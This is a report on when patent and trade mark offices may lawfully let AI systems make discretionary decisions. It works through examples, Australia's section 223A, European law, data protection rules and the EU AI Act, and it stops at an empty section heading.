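# When may a patent or trade mark office let an AI system make discretionary decisions?

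## What intellectual property offices decide, and what delegating a decision means

An intellectual property office is the public authority that grants patents and registers trade marks. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for up to twenty years from filing. A trade mark is a sign, such as a name or a logo, that buyers use to recognise whose goods or services they are getting. Registration lets the owner act against rivals who use the same sign or one confusingly close to it, and the owner can renew the registration indefinitely. Many countries run one office for both rights. In Europe, alongside the national offices, the European Patent Office (EPO) examines patent applications for its member states, and the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) registers trade marks and designs valid across the EU.

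A patent or trade mark office makes a series of decisions before an application becomes a right. Some only require checking that a fee was paid, while others require judgements on which experienced examiners disagree. Offices already use AI in work related to these decisions. *Intellectual Property policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a discussion paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists trade mark searching, examination and dealings with users. Letting an AI system make the decision itself goes further, and whether that makes sense depends a good deal on the decision.

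### A trade mark, from filing to registration

Suppose a company that makes garden parasols wants to register the name SOLFOLD as a trade mark. National rules differ in detail, but the steps are much the same everywhere. The company files an application form, and an official checks that it identifies the applicant, shows the mark clearly, lists the goods and comes with the fee. If it does, the office gives the application a filing date, which matters because an earlier application generally takes priority over a later one.

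Most offices then sort the goods and services into the 45 classes of the Nice Classification, an international list that puts parasols in class 18 and garden chairs in class 20. The examiner can usually look up the right class. But if the company had written "outdoor leisure accessories", the examiner would have to judge whether those words are clear enough to define an exclusive right.

The examiner then searches the register and considers whether there are legal grounds to refuse the mark. Absolute grounds concern the sign itself. FOLDING SHADE would fail as a mark for parasols because it merely describes the goods and competitors need the words too. A sign can also fail if buyers would not see it as a brand, if it misleads them, or if it offends public policy.

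Relative grounds concern conflicts with someone else's earlier right. Suppose another firm has already registered SUNFOLD for awnings. The examiner compares how the two names look and sound and what they mean, and considers how similar awnings are to parasols. The examiner then asks whether an average consumer, who seldom sees the marks side by side and remembers them imperfectly, would be likely to confuse them. The answer may vary by country, since a Spanish speaker will notice that *sol* means sun and many English speakers will not. WIPO observes that trade mark law rests on human perception and recollection, for both registration and infringement.

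Offices also differ over who raises a relative ground. Examiners in the United States and Australia refuse applications on relative grounds on their own initiative, while EUIPO leaves it to the owner of the earlier mark to object. Whether SOLFOLD is too close to SUNFOLD therefore arises as a matter between the applicant and the office in the United States and Australia, but as a dispute between two businesses at EUIPO.

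If the examiner finds a problem, she sends the company an objection. The company can argue against it, narrow its list of goods, or file evidence that the public already knows the name as a brand. It has a deadline to respond but can ask for more time. The examiner then accepts or refuses the application. After acceptance, the office publishes the mark and gives others a fixed period, two or three months in many places, to file an opposition. Both sides then submit evidence, and a hearing officer or panel decides. Germany and Japan register the mark first and hear oppositions afterwards. Even after registration, a competitor can ask for the mark to be revoked, for instance because the owner has not used it for five years (the period in the EU), or ask for a declaration that the office should never have registered it.

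### A patent, from filing to grant

The same company has designed a parasol with a hinge that folds sideways and a spring lock that holds it. Its patent application contains a description, drawings and, most importantly, claims, which are numbered sentences that set the limits of what the company wants to own. Officials check the formalities and assign the application to a technical class, which helps determine who examines it.

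That examiner searches the prior art. In most systems this means everything available to the public anywhere before the filing date, or before the date of an earlier application on which the company can rely. It includes patents, journal articles, sales catalogues and products in shops. The examiner then checks for novelty, which a claim lacks if a single earlier disclosure contains all of its features. If an old patent shows a parasol with both the sideways hinge and the spring lock, the examiner can cite the page that shows them, and the claim fails.

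Inventive step, which American law calls non-obviousness, is harder to judge. Suppose the old patent shows only the hinge, and a catalogue of camera tripods shows the lock. Nobody had put them together, so the claim is new. The examiner must still decide whether the combination would be obvious to what WIPO's description of the standard calls a "person skilled in the art". This person is a legal fiction, a competent practitioner who knows the field and does not invent. EPO examiners usually choose the closest piece of prior art, work out what technical problem the difference solves, and ask whether the skilled person, facing that problem, *would* have arrived at the claimed solution, not merely whether they *could* have. Each step leaves room for disagreement, for example about whether parasol designers read tripod catalogues. An examiner who has just read the application also already knows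 the solution, which makes any combination look more obvious than it was.

The examiner must also decide whether the invention is of a kind that patents can cover, whether industry can use it, and whether the description would enable a skilled reader to reproduce it. The examiner and applicant can exchange objections and amendments for years before the office grants or refuses the patent. At the EPO, a third party has nine months after grant to file an opposition, and national courts can revoke the patent later. Some other offices hear oppositions before grant.

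In many systems a search is not formally a decision, and nobody appeals against it. But if the search misses the tripod catalogue, the examiner never considers whether to combine it with the old patent. An office that looks only at who signed the grant will therefore overlook much of what determined it.

### Rules, standards and choices

Some of the decisions in these two files only require applying a fixed rule, such as a deadline for paying a fee. People may dispute the facts, but once the facts are known the outcome follows, and a conventional program can produce it without AI. According to slides by the EPO Staff Committee, which represents the office's employees, the EPO has already automated decisions on loss of rights for unpaid fees. Such decisions can be serious even though they take no judgement, because an applicant can lose the whole application.

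Deciding obviousness or likelihood of confusion, by contrast, means evaluating facts against an open standard. The legislature has set the standard and left officials and courts to work out, case by case, what meets it. The law still treats each question as having a right answer, so an examiner who finds SOLFOLD confusingly close to SUNFOLD cannot register it anyway out of sympathy.

For some requests for more time, an official can choose among several lawful outcomes. Where a statute says that the office *may* excuse a late filing, the official can accept that the applicant's lawyer fell ill and still refuse the request, or allow two months when the applicant asked for four.

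Lawyers often keep the word "discretion" for choices of this last sort. German administrative law has separate terms for interpreting an open standard and for choosing a legal consequence. Lawyers draw this distinction largely because the two kinds of decision are reviewed differently. A tribunal that disagrees with an official about obviousness can, in principle, replace the official's answer with its own. A court reviewing a true choice asks the narrower question of whether the official considered the right things, ignored the wrong ones and stayed within her powers. The wording of the statute determines which kind of review applies, so decisions that look similar can be reviewed differently. Under the European Patent Convention, the treaty that governs the EPO, an applicant who missed a deadline despite taking "all due care" is entitled to have the lost right restored if the other conditions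 are met. Deciding whether the applicant took that care is an evaluation. If the treaty said that the office "may" restore the right, rather than "shall", the office would also have a choice.

This report uses "discretionary decision" in a wide sense, to mean any decision for which the law leaves the official a choice or an evaluation. The narrow usage would leave out most of what matters here, including nearly everything a patent examiner does. The wide sense covers evaluations, such as those of inventive step and likelihood of confusion, as well as choices, such as whether to excuse a late filing. Both raise the same initial difficulty, that nobody can write the answer down in advance as a rule. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, argues that authorities can use AI where a discretionary power involves correlations. Judging two names against thousands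 of earlier comparisons plausibly fits that description, but deciding whether a lawyer's illness excuses a late filing fits it less well, since so much depends on the facts of the case.

*The Tale of Two Automated States* points out that "discretion" means something very different when an authority applies the law to an individual than when it decides how to spend public resources. An office exercises the second kind when it sets its budget or chooses which backlog to clear first. These choices raise different problems from the decision on a single application, so they are set aside here.

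### How far AI enters a decision

An AI system can contribute to a decision without making it. The table sets out a scale of AI involvement, with the SOLFOLD application as the example at every level.

| Level of AI involvement | What the system does | What the examiner does |
|---|---|---|
| Search aid | Finds earlier marks that resemble SOLFOLD and ranks them | Reads the results, compares the marks, decides |
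| Recommendation | Rates confusion with SUNFOLD as likely | Weighs the rating against her own assessment, decides |
| Draft decision | Writes a refusal with reasons | Checks, edits or discards the draft, decides |
| Decision with human sign-off | Produces a finished refusal | Approves or rejects it |
| Decision without a person | Issues the refusal | Nothing, unless the case comes to her by referral or challenge |

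The first three levels are *decision support*, in which the system searches, ranks, flags or drafts and a person decides. The last is *delegation*, in which the system's output takes legal effect without a person deciding the case. Australian legislation already allows computer programs to make some decisions this way.

It is harder to tell who decides when an officer signs off on refusals proposed by an AI system. The officer has decided if she has looked at both marks and would have stopped a bad refusal. But if she approves one refusal every twenty seconds (an invented figure), she seems to contribute little besides her signature, and the office has in practice delegated the decision. To distinguish these cases, one has to know what she reads, how long she takes and how often she says no, because her formal role does not help much.

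Preiss (2025), in *IP offices relying more on AI*, reports officials saying that human examiners should remain responsible for final decisions. The EPO's AI policy is similar, and the office's staff representatives have criticised it. In a letter published by Techrights (2025), they object that the policy is "human-centric" only in the sense that people take the final decisions. They argue that without systematic human review of the intermediate steps, AI influences the outcome and people lose control, so the policy draws no boundary between assistance and decision-making. The staff have an interest in the matter, but the missed tripod catalogue supports their argument, because it shows that an examiner can reason correctly about obviousness and still reach the wrong result when a machine ranks the decisive document four-hundredth. The argument goes a little too far, however, since examiners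 have for decades relied on search software they could not inspect. It seems better to consider each step separately than to treat every search tool as a decision-maker.

The Australian Government drew a related distinction in comments to WIPO, asking what records of the reasons an office should keep where AI makes the decision, where AI assists, and where AI "makes part of a decision". The SOLFOLD file could fall into the last category. A system might settle the classification without human oversight, only suggest similar marks, and play no part in the opposition. Because one application can sit at several levels of the scale at once, a reader learns very little about who decided what from the statement that "the office uses AI in examination".

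In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli (2026) compares a hypothetical fully automated welfare decision with a hypothetical semi-automated licensing procedure. The two cases show how algorithmic processes may erode the right to be heard, adequate reasons and meaningful human oversight. Having a person in the procedure does not by itself guarantee any of these safeguards.

### How WIPO put the question

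WIPO took up the delegation of decisions as a small part of a much larger discussion of AI, which ranged from whether machines can be inventors or authors to whether the law should create new rights in data. WIPO's *Draft Issues Paper on Intellectual Property Policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) listed thirteen issues for comment, and the last, on accountability for administrative decisions, contained only two questions. The first was whether there should be measures, such as transparency about the use of AI, to ensure accountability where AI applications take decisions. The second was whether legislation needs to change "to facilitate decision-making by AI applications", for example the provisions on the powers and discretions of designated officials. In both questions WIPO more or less assumed that AI would take decisions, and it did not ask whether it should.

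The revised version of 2020 starts further back. It has five questions:

- Should offices allow AI to take decisions on applications, and what legal questions does that raise?
- Which types of decision can AI determine?
- What would ensure accountability, and which principles should the AI applications follow?
- Do laws need to change, either to facilitate decisions by AI or to deal with their consequences?
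- Can existing appeal mechanisms cope with appeals against decisions made by AI?

WIPO answered none of the questions because it wanted to stay neutral, and it did not change the text where submissions conflicted. It also left out questions of ethics, standards and privacy because it considered them beyond its mandate. WIPO reissued the paper with edits in 2026, adding an editor's note that it still mainly reflects the position in 2020. The questions are still relevant, but the paper is long out of date as evidence of what AI systems can do.

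WIPO held a public consultation between the two versions. Its *Submissions Received on the Draft Issues Paper on IP Policy and AI* counts more than 250 responses from governments, professional bodies, companies and individuals. IPWatchdog (2020), a trade publication, named Ericsson, Huawei, Intel, Siemens and Tencent among the companies. WIPO had asked only whether it had identified the right issues and had said that answers were not required, so many respondents wrote questions of their own, which are not firm positions.

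Some respondents had little to add on this issue. AIPLA (2020), the American Intellectual Property Law Association, accepted the wording and pointed to work on standards for explainable AI. Germany commented heavily on other parts of WIPO's draft but not on the two accountability questions. It did ask how offices would cope with a likely surge of AI-generated patent applications. If that surge comes, it will be one of the stronger practical arguments for delegation. Others addressed a point the draft had skipped. Costa, an individual respondent from Portugal, asked whether offices should allow automated decisions in granting rights, and specifically in the substantive examination of patents. Switzerland, in its mark-up of the draft, asked what would follow from using AI to examine trade marks and decide on similarity.

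4iP Council, a research organisation concerned mainly with patents, came closest to welcoming delegation. Its *Draft note on the WIPO paper*, submitted on behalf of its managing director, asks whether people might more easily accept AI decisions at first instance, on patentability and prior art, if a human judge hears the appeal. The idea is attractive because it would reserve scarce human attention for the cases that somebody cares enough to contest. It works best where each wrong decision has a loser with the money and motive to appeal, as in an opposition between two companies. It works much less well when the office grants a patent it should have refused, because the applicant has what it wanted and will not appeal. The competitors harmed by the patent were not parties, and may learn of it only when its owner writes to them.

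The same note suggests that all patent offices might use the same AI software, updated by agreement, with WIPO as a central node, and that this would remove problems of accountability between them. Shared software would make decisions more uniform, but it would also repeat its mistakes in every country, whereas now a second office's own search sometimes catches what the first one missed. Patent law also differs between countries. WIPO notes that the European Patent Convention excludes computer programs as such from patents, while the United States has no specific exclusion for software. If a system decides well under one of these laws, that does not show it can do so under the other. The suggestion that WIPO might run shared software seems less far-fetched now than it did in 2020. *From AI Policy to AI Infrastructure* describes WIPO as moving beyond hosting discussions to designing parts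 of the technical and administrative infrastructure, and raises the question of how member states will oversee that work.

Other respondents put the safeguards earlier in the process. In *Invited comments on WIPO Conversation on Intellectual Property (IP) and Artificial Intelligence*, Perdue (2020), an American patent lawyer, wanted offices to tell applicants which steps relied on AI and which involved an examiner. An applicant who thinks the tool has misread the claims could then say so and guide a better search. INPI (2020), the French office, asked whether a duty of transparency should apply whatever the degree of AI involvement, and whether each decision should state how much the AI contributed and what data it processed. Under such a duty, an office might have to disclose the use of a search aid just as it would a refusal delegated to AI. The International Trademark Association (INTA),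 in *Comments on the WIPO Draft Issues Paper* (2020), asked for review and appeal, and for remedies when AI fails or has bugs. Such remedies would cover a gap in 4iP Council's suggestion, because a software fault can spoil thousands of decisions at once, while an appeal corrects only the one before the judge.

In their comments on accountability, none of the respondents just named proposes that the confidence an office demands of a system should rise with the seriousness of the decision, or that an office should assess a system together with the particular task it will perform. The closest proposal came four years later, from outside the consultation. Covilla argues that the conditions for using AI in discretionary decisions, including the duty of care, the giving of reasons and judicial review, should focus on the decision's impact on the people it affects. This ties the safeguards to the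 stakes but does not specify how often the system must be right.

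## Checking whether the law lets a computer decide

Patent and trade mark statutes usually give the power to decide to one named officer, such as a commissioner or registrar, who delegates most of it to staff. An examiner who refuses to register the trade mark SOLFOLD acts on that officer's authority. A computer program has no such authority unless legislation gives it. If the office lets a program decide without that authority, the applicant may be able to have the refusal set aside, even if it was right on the merits.

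An office should therefore settle the legal position before it spends money on testing. It has to find out whether a statute lets a program exercise the power, whose decision it legally is, whether the power calls for someone to consider each case, and whether data protection or AI legislation adds further limits. Australia's intellectual property statutes have contained express provisions on computer decisions since 2018, and these are a good starting point because they are so broad.

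### Section 223A of Australia's Patents Act

The Australian Parliament's *Intellectual Property Laws Amendment (Productivity Commission Response Part 1 and Other Measures)* (2018) added section 223A to the Patents Act, with effect from 25 August 2018. Its first subsection lets the Commissioner of Patents arrange for computer programs, "under the Commissioner's control", to do anything the Commissioner may or must do under the Act, including making decisions, exercising powers, meeting obligations and taking any related step. The Commissioner "is taken to have" made the program's decision, and may substitute another if satisfied that it is incorrect. The Trade Marks, Designs and Plant Breeder's Rights Acts contain matching provisions, which Australia listed in its reply to a questionnaire from WIPO (2020).

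The section does not distinguish between a decision about an unpaid fee and a finding of obviousness, so on its wording the Commissioner could hand either to a computer program. It also does not define "computer program", so a language model plausibly counts, just as a date calculator does.

The only express condition is that the Commissioner control the system. An office that runs a fixed version of a model on its own machines, and can switch it off, presumably meets this condition. An office that sends its files to a supplier who changes the model without notice has a weaker case, because the Commissioner would be responsible for decisions made by a version she had never approved.

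The power also covers steps that are not decisions. In Patentology's *Computerised Decision-Making* (2018), the blogger Mark Summerfield points out that issuing an examination report neither accepts nor refuses an application, but fits easily within the broader wording about powers and related steps. The correction power covers only decisions, so Summerfield thinks an applicant who receives a bad computer-written report may have to answer it in the usual way, at their own expense.

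### Why Parliament listed no permitted decisions

The original plan was much more cautious. IP Australia (2015), which administers all four kinds of right, consulted the public on automating "simple, high-volume decisions" that involve no judgement. Its case study was a request for more time on a design application. A staff member considers the request, and the office advertises it if it looks allowable. If nobody objects in time, someone must reopen the file just to grant the request, and IP Australia wanted a program to do this instead.

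IP Australia proposed to list the permitted actions in regulations. Adding to the list would have required consultation and approval by the Minister and the Federal Executive Council, which formally approves regulations. Among its examples, IP Australia considered some actions always suitable for automation, such as issuing a certificate. It considered others suitable only after any judgement had been made, such as registering a trade mark once the opposition period had passed without an opposition.

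The Law Council of Australia's intellectual property committee supported the list in *Expanded use of automated processes by IP Australia* (2015). It asked that officials be able to undo a computer decision easily, and warned that someone would have to keep the regulations up to date.

The first draft bill kept the list. In the accompanying memorandum, *Exposure Draft of the Intellectual Property Laws Amendment Bill 2017* (2016), IP Australia limited automation to decisions named in a legislative instrument, on which it would consult again, and said this would give stakeholders certainty. IP Australia's *Exposure Draft of the Intellectual Property Laws Amendment* (2017) explains that the next draft dropped the list because computing was improving so fast that nobody could predict which decisions would become suitable, and Parliament would have to keep amending a list. IP Australia also wanted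 programs to be able to carry out the steps around a decision as well as make the decision itself.

This is a fair argument against putting a list in an Act. It is much weaker against a list in regulations or a legislative instrument, which the government can change without a new Act. IP Australia had twice proposed a list of that kind. Dropping it meant the office did not have to consult and seek approval for each addition, but everyone else had liked the list because it required both.

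IP Australia offered two undertakings instead of the list. At first, it would use programs only where a decision needed no judgement and the facts were undisputed. The Commissioner or Registrar would also approve each use directly, without delegating the task to another employee. Neither undertaking appears in section 223A. A court may consult an explanatory memorandum to resolve an ambiguity, but the words "any purposes" are not obviously ambiguous. In any case, IP Australia said the restriction to simple decisions would apply only "initially".

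Three public submissions on the 2017 draft discussed the computer provisions. According to IP Australia's summary, which Patentology quotes, they asked for computer decisions to be defined in a legislative instrument or limited by type, and for anyone harmed by one to have an additional right to be heard. IP Australia refused both requests. It said that existing appeal rights would apply as if the Commissioner had decided personally, that a dissatisfied person could contact staff, and that it would develop a "governance framework" for determining how decisions are computerised.

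Parliament did not pursue the issue. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee (2018) described the provisions in one paragraph and noted that the Senate's Scrutiny of Bills Committee, whose job includes checking for excessive administrative powers, had considered the bill and made no comment.

### What became of the governance framework

IP Australia does not appear to have published a document of that description. IP Australia's *Celebrating AI modernisation this Innovation Month* describes the office's AI and automated decision tools as subject to "strict governance policies" and human oversight, and refers readers to an AI transparency statement. IP Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* announces that statement and links it to the federal government's policy on responsible AI. An applicant who wants to know whether a program may refuse a request for more time,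 and on what conditions, needs more specific information than these assurances.

The silence would not be unusual. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees freedom of information, searched the websites of 23 federal agencies that have statutory authority to automate decisions. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, OAIC's report, records that four agencies disclosed that they automate decisions, nine mentioned the subject without confirming any use, and ten did not mention it. None had published guidelines or policies on automated decisions. OAIC withheld the agencies' names, so we can't tell whether IP Australia was among them. The review was also limited to keyword searches that any member of the public could run, and an agency with authority to automate decisions may not have automated any.

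OAIC recommends that agencies publish a list of the decisions they automate, with examples and the policies behind them. Eight years earlier, users of the patent system had asked for a similar list, but in a legislative instrument. That would have limited the Commissioner's power, whereas a list on a website only tells people how she is using it. An office drafting its own framework could still get much of the benefit of a legislative list by publishing each authorisation before it takes effect and naming in it the exact provision the program will apply. Authorising "examination" would be far too broad because examination is a series of different decisions, as the SOLFOLD file showed.

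### Whose decision it is

An Australian tax case from May 2018 shows why Parliament needed the rule that the Commissioner "is taken to have" made the decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, a taxpayer received a letter saying that if he paid a lump sum by a certain date, he would owe nothing more, not even interest. A tax officer had produced the letter by entering details into a system for standard letters, without having decided to waive the interest. The tax office later demanded the interest. A majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter recorded no decision, because nobody had gone through a mental process and concluded that the interest should be waived. Kerr J disagreed, partly because the law would have to deal with decisions in which people play less and less of a part.

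On the majority's reasoning, a fully automated refusal might not be a decision. If so, the applicant would have nothing to appeal against, and an applicant who received an automated grant could not be sure of keeping it. Section 223A removes this doubt by treating the program's decision as the Commissioner's, so the ordinary rights of appeal apply. The Administrative Review Tribunal has since replaced the tribunal named in the 2018 Act, and IP Australia's *Rights of appeal from decisions of the Registrar* lists it alongside the courts.

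The Commissioner must accept a patent application if "satisfied", on the balance of probabilities, that the invention meets the legal requirements. Section 223A treats the Commissioner as having made the computer's decision, but does not expressly treat her as having been satisfied of anything. A court would probably read the section as covering both, since it would otherwise be useless for much of what the Commissioner does. An office drafting a new provision could avoid the argument by expressly covering states of mind.

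Attribution also gives the public someone to hold responsible, which federal policy now requires. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), whose lawyers draft Australia's federal bills, updated its advice to agencies on 5 March 2026. Under OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), a provision authorising automated decisions must nominate a natural person, by position or title, as ultimately responsible. This will usually be the Minister or someone senior in the agency. The Commissioner of Patents fits this well enough. But if the system made, say, several thousand decisions a week, how much she could know about them would depend on how the office was managed, not on the wording of the statute.

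### Powers that call for individual consideration

The office can exceed its powers by how it uses the program, even with a clear statute and a responsible officer. If legislation provides that an official *may* act, the person affected is entitled to have the official consider their case. An official who treats a policy as settling every case in advance "fetters" the discretion, which makes the decision unlawful.

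A public body may adopt a policy on how it uses its discretion. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a British ministry paid grants towards new equipment but had a rule against paying for items that cost less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The ministry listened to the company but refused a grant, and the House of Lords upheld the refusal. A department that handles a great many applications may adopt a policy precise enough to be called a rule, provided it stays willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

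A conventional program may be unable to exercise discretion. Suppose a trade mark office programs its system to refuse every request for an extension filed more than, say, 60 days late. One applicant who misses that limit explains that a flood destroyed its lawyer's office and cut off the town. The form has no field for this reason, and the system refuses the request. If the statute allows extensions for circumstances beyond a person's control, the office has applied its own 60-day limit instead of deciding, as Parliament required, whether the flood was such a circumstance.

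A language model is somewhat better placed here, since it can read the letter about the flood and take account of it. Older legal writing on automation tends to assume that a machine cannot depart from its rules, which is no longer true in general. But a model can be rigid in less visible ways. If it has learned from past rulings in which officials nearly always refused late requests, it may mention the flood in its decision but give it hardly any weight. A court also has to decide whether what the model does counts as "consideration" in the legal sense, which is a separate question from whether the decision was good. The safest arrangement for a power of this kind is to refer any case in which the applicant raises something unusual to a person.

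The problem is slightly different for evaluations. An examiner must refuse a confusingly similar mark, so strictly speaking there is no discretion to fetter. But if the office refuses every mark that scores above 0.8 for similarity to an earlier one (again an invented figure), it has replaced the legal test, which concerns what an average consumer would think, with a test of its own. The office can use the score as evidence when applying the legal test, but it cannot substitute the score for that test unless the legislature changes the law.

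OPC treats choices and evaluations together. Its examples of judgement include deciding whether to grant a licence and whether a person has made reasonable efforts, a test very close to the EPO's requirement that applicants show "all due care". Agencies that want programs to make such decisions should take advice from the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a draft. They should expect Senate committees to ask whether the decisions are discretionary or evaluative, and whether the system might apply fixed criteria to cases that deserve individual treatment. Using AI also raises questions about ethical principles and guardrails. Section 223A would very likely be harder to pass today than it was in 2018.

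The guidance is advice on drafting and does not change existing Acts. It calls for express authority only where the system itself makes an administrative decision under legislation. OPC also counts a tool that summarises a file or recommends an outcome as automation, with the same risks of bias and inaccuracy, but such a tool does not need express authority. An office could therefore avoid the requirement by leaving the final step to a person, even if that person does very little.

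### Robodebt and the reforms that followed

Much of this caution in Australia comes from Robodebt, a scheme the government used between 2015 and 2019 to pursue people for welfare overpayments. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six therefore appeared to have earned money all year. The government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. OAIC reports that a Royal Commission found the scheme did not comply with the income rules in the social security legislation.

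Since 2001, as OAIC also notes, social security law had allowed the responsible Secretary to arrange for programs to make decisions, in words much like those of section 223A. The scheme was unlawful because its calculation was wrong in law, and a general permission to use programs could not make it lawful. IP Australia had accepted in its 2017 memorandum that a program's decision must meet all the requirements of the provision it applies, just as a person's must. A patent office therefore needs someone with legal training to compare what the system does with the wording of every statutory provision it applies.

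In 2023 the Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government, with a clear way to seek review, plain-language notice to the public and a body to monitor the systems. The Attorney-General's Department then consulted on transparency and safeguards in its paper *Use of automated decision-making by government*. As of March 2026, OPC was still telling agencies to obtain authority in their own legislation. OAIC counted 64 statutes that provide for automated decisions, each in its own wording.

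A general reform to the Privacy Act takes effect on 10 December 2026 (Clarke, Dawson and colleagues, 2026). It applies to organisations that have arranged for a program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one. They will have to describe the practice in their privacy policies if the program uses personal information and the decision could significantly affect an individual. The OAIC sought views on guidance for these duties in *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026). The Privacy Act binds IP Australia as a federal agency, so the public may learn a little more about its use of section 223A. However, the duties apply only where individuals and their personal information are involved, and most patent office decisions concern companies and machines.

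### Germany and Finland

Some legislatures, unlike Australia's, have excluded discretionary decisions from full automation. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). Under section 24, an authority that uses automatic systems must also take account of facts the person has put forward that matter to the individual case and that the automatic procedure would not pick up, such as those in the letter about the flood.

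Section 35a is narrower than a ban on automating anything that needs judgement. A margin of assessment exists only where the courts accept an authority's evaluation within limits, as they do with grades in some examinations. Inventive step is an open standard, but German courts review it in full, so the patent office has no such margin when it applies the standard. As worded, the prohibition would therefore cover a true choice, such as whether to grant an indulgence that the statute leaves to the office, but not a finding that an invention is obvious. This report defines discretionary decisions widely, so a large share of them fall outside the German bar.

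Section 35a does not apply to the German Patent and Trade Mark Office, because section 2 of the same Act excludes the office's proceedings. It therefore neither permits nor forbids automation there. Special legislation applies instead. The German Patent Act assigns the work of an examining section to a technical member of the patent division, who must be a qualified person, so a program cannot fill the role. Unless the law is amended, this requirement is a more serious obstacle to automated patent grants than section 35a would have been.

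Finland took a different approach in 2023, when it added rules on automated decisions to its own Administrative Procedure Act after the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman had criticised the legal basis of automated tax decisions. An authority may decide a matter automatically if it has assessed in advance that no part of the matter calls for case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do.

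This second possibility suits registration work rather well. An examiner could decide that SOLFOLD is not confusingly similar to any earlier mark, and a program could then accept the application, publish it and register it when the opposition period ends. IP Australia proposed much the same division in 2015, with a program finishing the case after a person had made the judgements. Finland's rules also require the automated part to follow processing rules that people have written beforehand, so even a very accurate system cannot make the decision if it learned its criteria from past cases.

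The German and Finnish approaches protect against a program that cannot respond to the individual case, but they are less useful for sorting decisions by how much harm a mistake would do. The German test allows a computer to decide that a right has lapsed for an unpaid fee, because that decision involves no discretion, even though the applicant may lose the whole right. Australia's provision has the opposite defect because it leaves every such distinction to the Commissioner. A legislature starting afresh could combine a broad enabling power with published authorisations for each type of decision, roughly as IP Australia first proposed. That would avoid both a permanent ban based on what computers could do in 2017 and a permission with hardly any conditions.

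### Laws that say who must decide

Like the German Patent Act, the rules governing the EPO and EUIPO specify people. Under Article 18 of the European Patent Convention, an EPO examining division consists of three technically qualified examiners. An opposition division must also have three, at least two of whom took no part in granting the patent. At EUIPO, groups of three members normally decide oppositions, and at least one member must be legally qualified.

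Legislators wrote these provisions to secure expertise and impartiality, without AI in mind, but they in effect reserve the decision to people. Under the EPO's implementing rules, documents that a computer produces automatically may omit an employee's name, which is consistent with the automated notices of lost rights that the office already issues. But a rule about names on documents can hardly override the treaty's requirement that a division decide on grant. To let a system replace the division, the contracting states would have to revise the Convention at a diplomatic conference.

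The examiners may use AI while they decide, and Article 18 does not specify how much of the reasoning must be their own. The staff representatives complain that the EPO has drawn no boundary between assistance and decision-making. Their complaint applies partly to the treaty itself, which specifies who must decide but gives little guidance on what deciding involves.

### Data protection and the EU AI Act

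Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a trade mark has legal effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards for the person's rights. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of cases in which such decisions are allowed, under much the same three headings.

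The exception for authorised decisions is the natural one for a national patent or trade mark office. A provision copied from section 223A would authorise the decisions but might not provide adequate safeguards, since it gives the affected person no right to put a case to a human being before or after the program decides. The additional right to be heard that IP Australia refused in 2018 would have partly filled that gap.

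The GDPR protects only natural persons, so a sole trader who applies for SOLFOLD can rely on Article 22 but a company that files an identical application cannot. An office is unlikely to run separate procedures for the two, so it makes sense to build the safeguards for every applicant.

Having an examiner sign each decision may not take an office outside Article 22. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a case in which the German credit agency SCHUFA had scored how likely a person was to repay, and a lender had used the score to refuse a loan. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The Court was concerned about a gap in protection when one company produces a score and another acts on it, so applying the ruling to a system and an examiner within one office would extend it. Still, an examiner who approves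 a proposed refusal every twenty seconds is drawing very strongly on the system's output.

EUIPO is an EU body, so it must respect an equivalent right under the separate regulation on data protection in EU institutions. The EPO is an international organisation outside the EU and is not bound by EU data protection law, but Article 24 of its own data protection rules is the counterpart of the GDPR right. An individual inventor who applies for a European patent therefore has similar protection, but enforces it through the EPO's internal procedures and cannot take the matter to a national data protection authority.

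The EU AI Act's strictest duties for systems in public administration do not cover granting patents or registering trade marks. These duties, which include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Its entry on public services concerns eligibility for essential assistance such as welfare and healthcare, which does not include patents. The Commission can add new uses to the list, but only within the existing areas.

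The entry on justice might apply to some of this work. It covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. That includes systems used in this way by a court hearing patent appeals, but not by an examiner deciding whether SOLFOLD is descriptive, because she is not a judicial authority. Opposition proceedings are harder to classify, since the panel decides a dispute between two parties on evidence and argument, much as a court does, but is part of an administrative office. If the panel counts as administrative, an office could automate all trade mark examination and opposition without taking on any of the Act's high-risk duties.

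## Ranking decisions by judgement and by gravity

An office that may legally automate decisions still has to choose which ones. That choice depends mainly on how much judgement a decision needs and how much harm a wrong answer does. The two often go together, since obviousness is hard to judge and patents can be worth a lot of money. But some decisions need little judgement and can still do serious harm, as when a right lapses over an unpaid fee. In its 2015 consultation, IP Australia put cancelling a right on the same list of simple decisions as issuing a certificate. A misspelt certificate is a nuisance, but an owner whose trade mark is mistakenly removed from the register may be unable to stop others from copying it.

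The Spanish office has ranked its work by quality and efficiency instead. Digital Watch's *The WIPO conversation on intellectual property and frontier technologies* (2022) records a talk by Ana Arredondo Macua, who described how the office listed the processes it could automate and ranked them with a matrix of those two criteria. Such a matrix shows where automation would help most, but before delegating a decision, an office also needs to know how much damage an error would do.

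### How much judgement a decision needs

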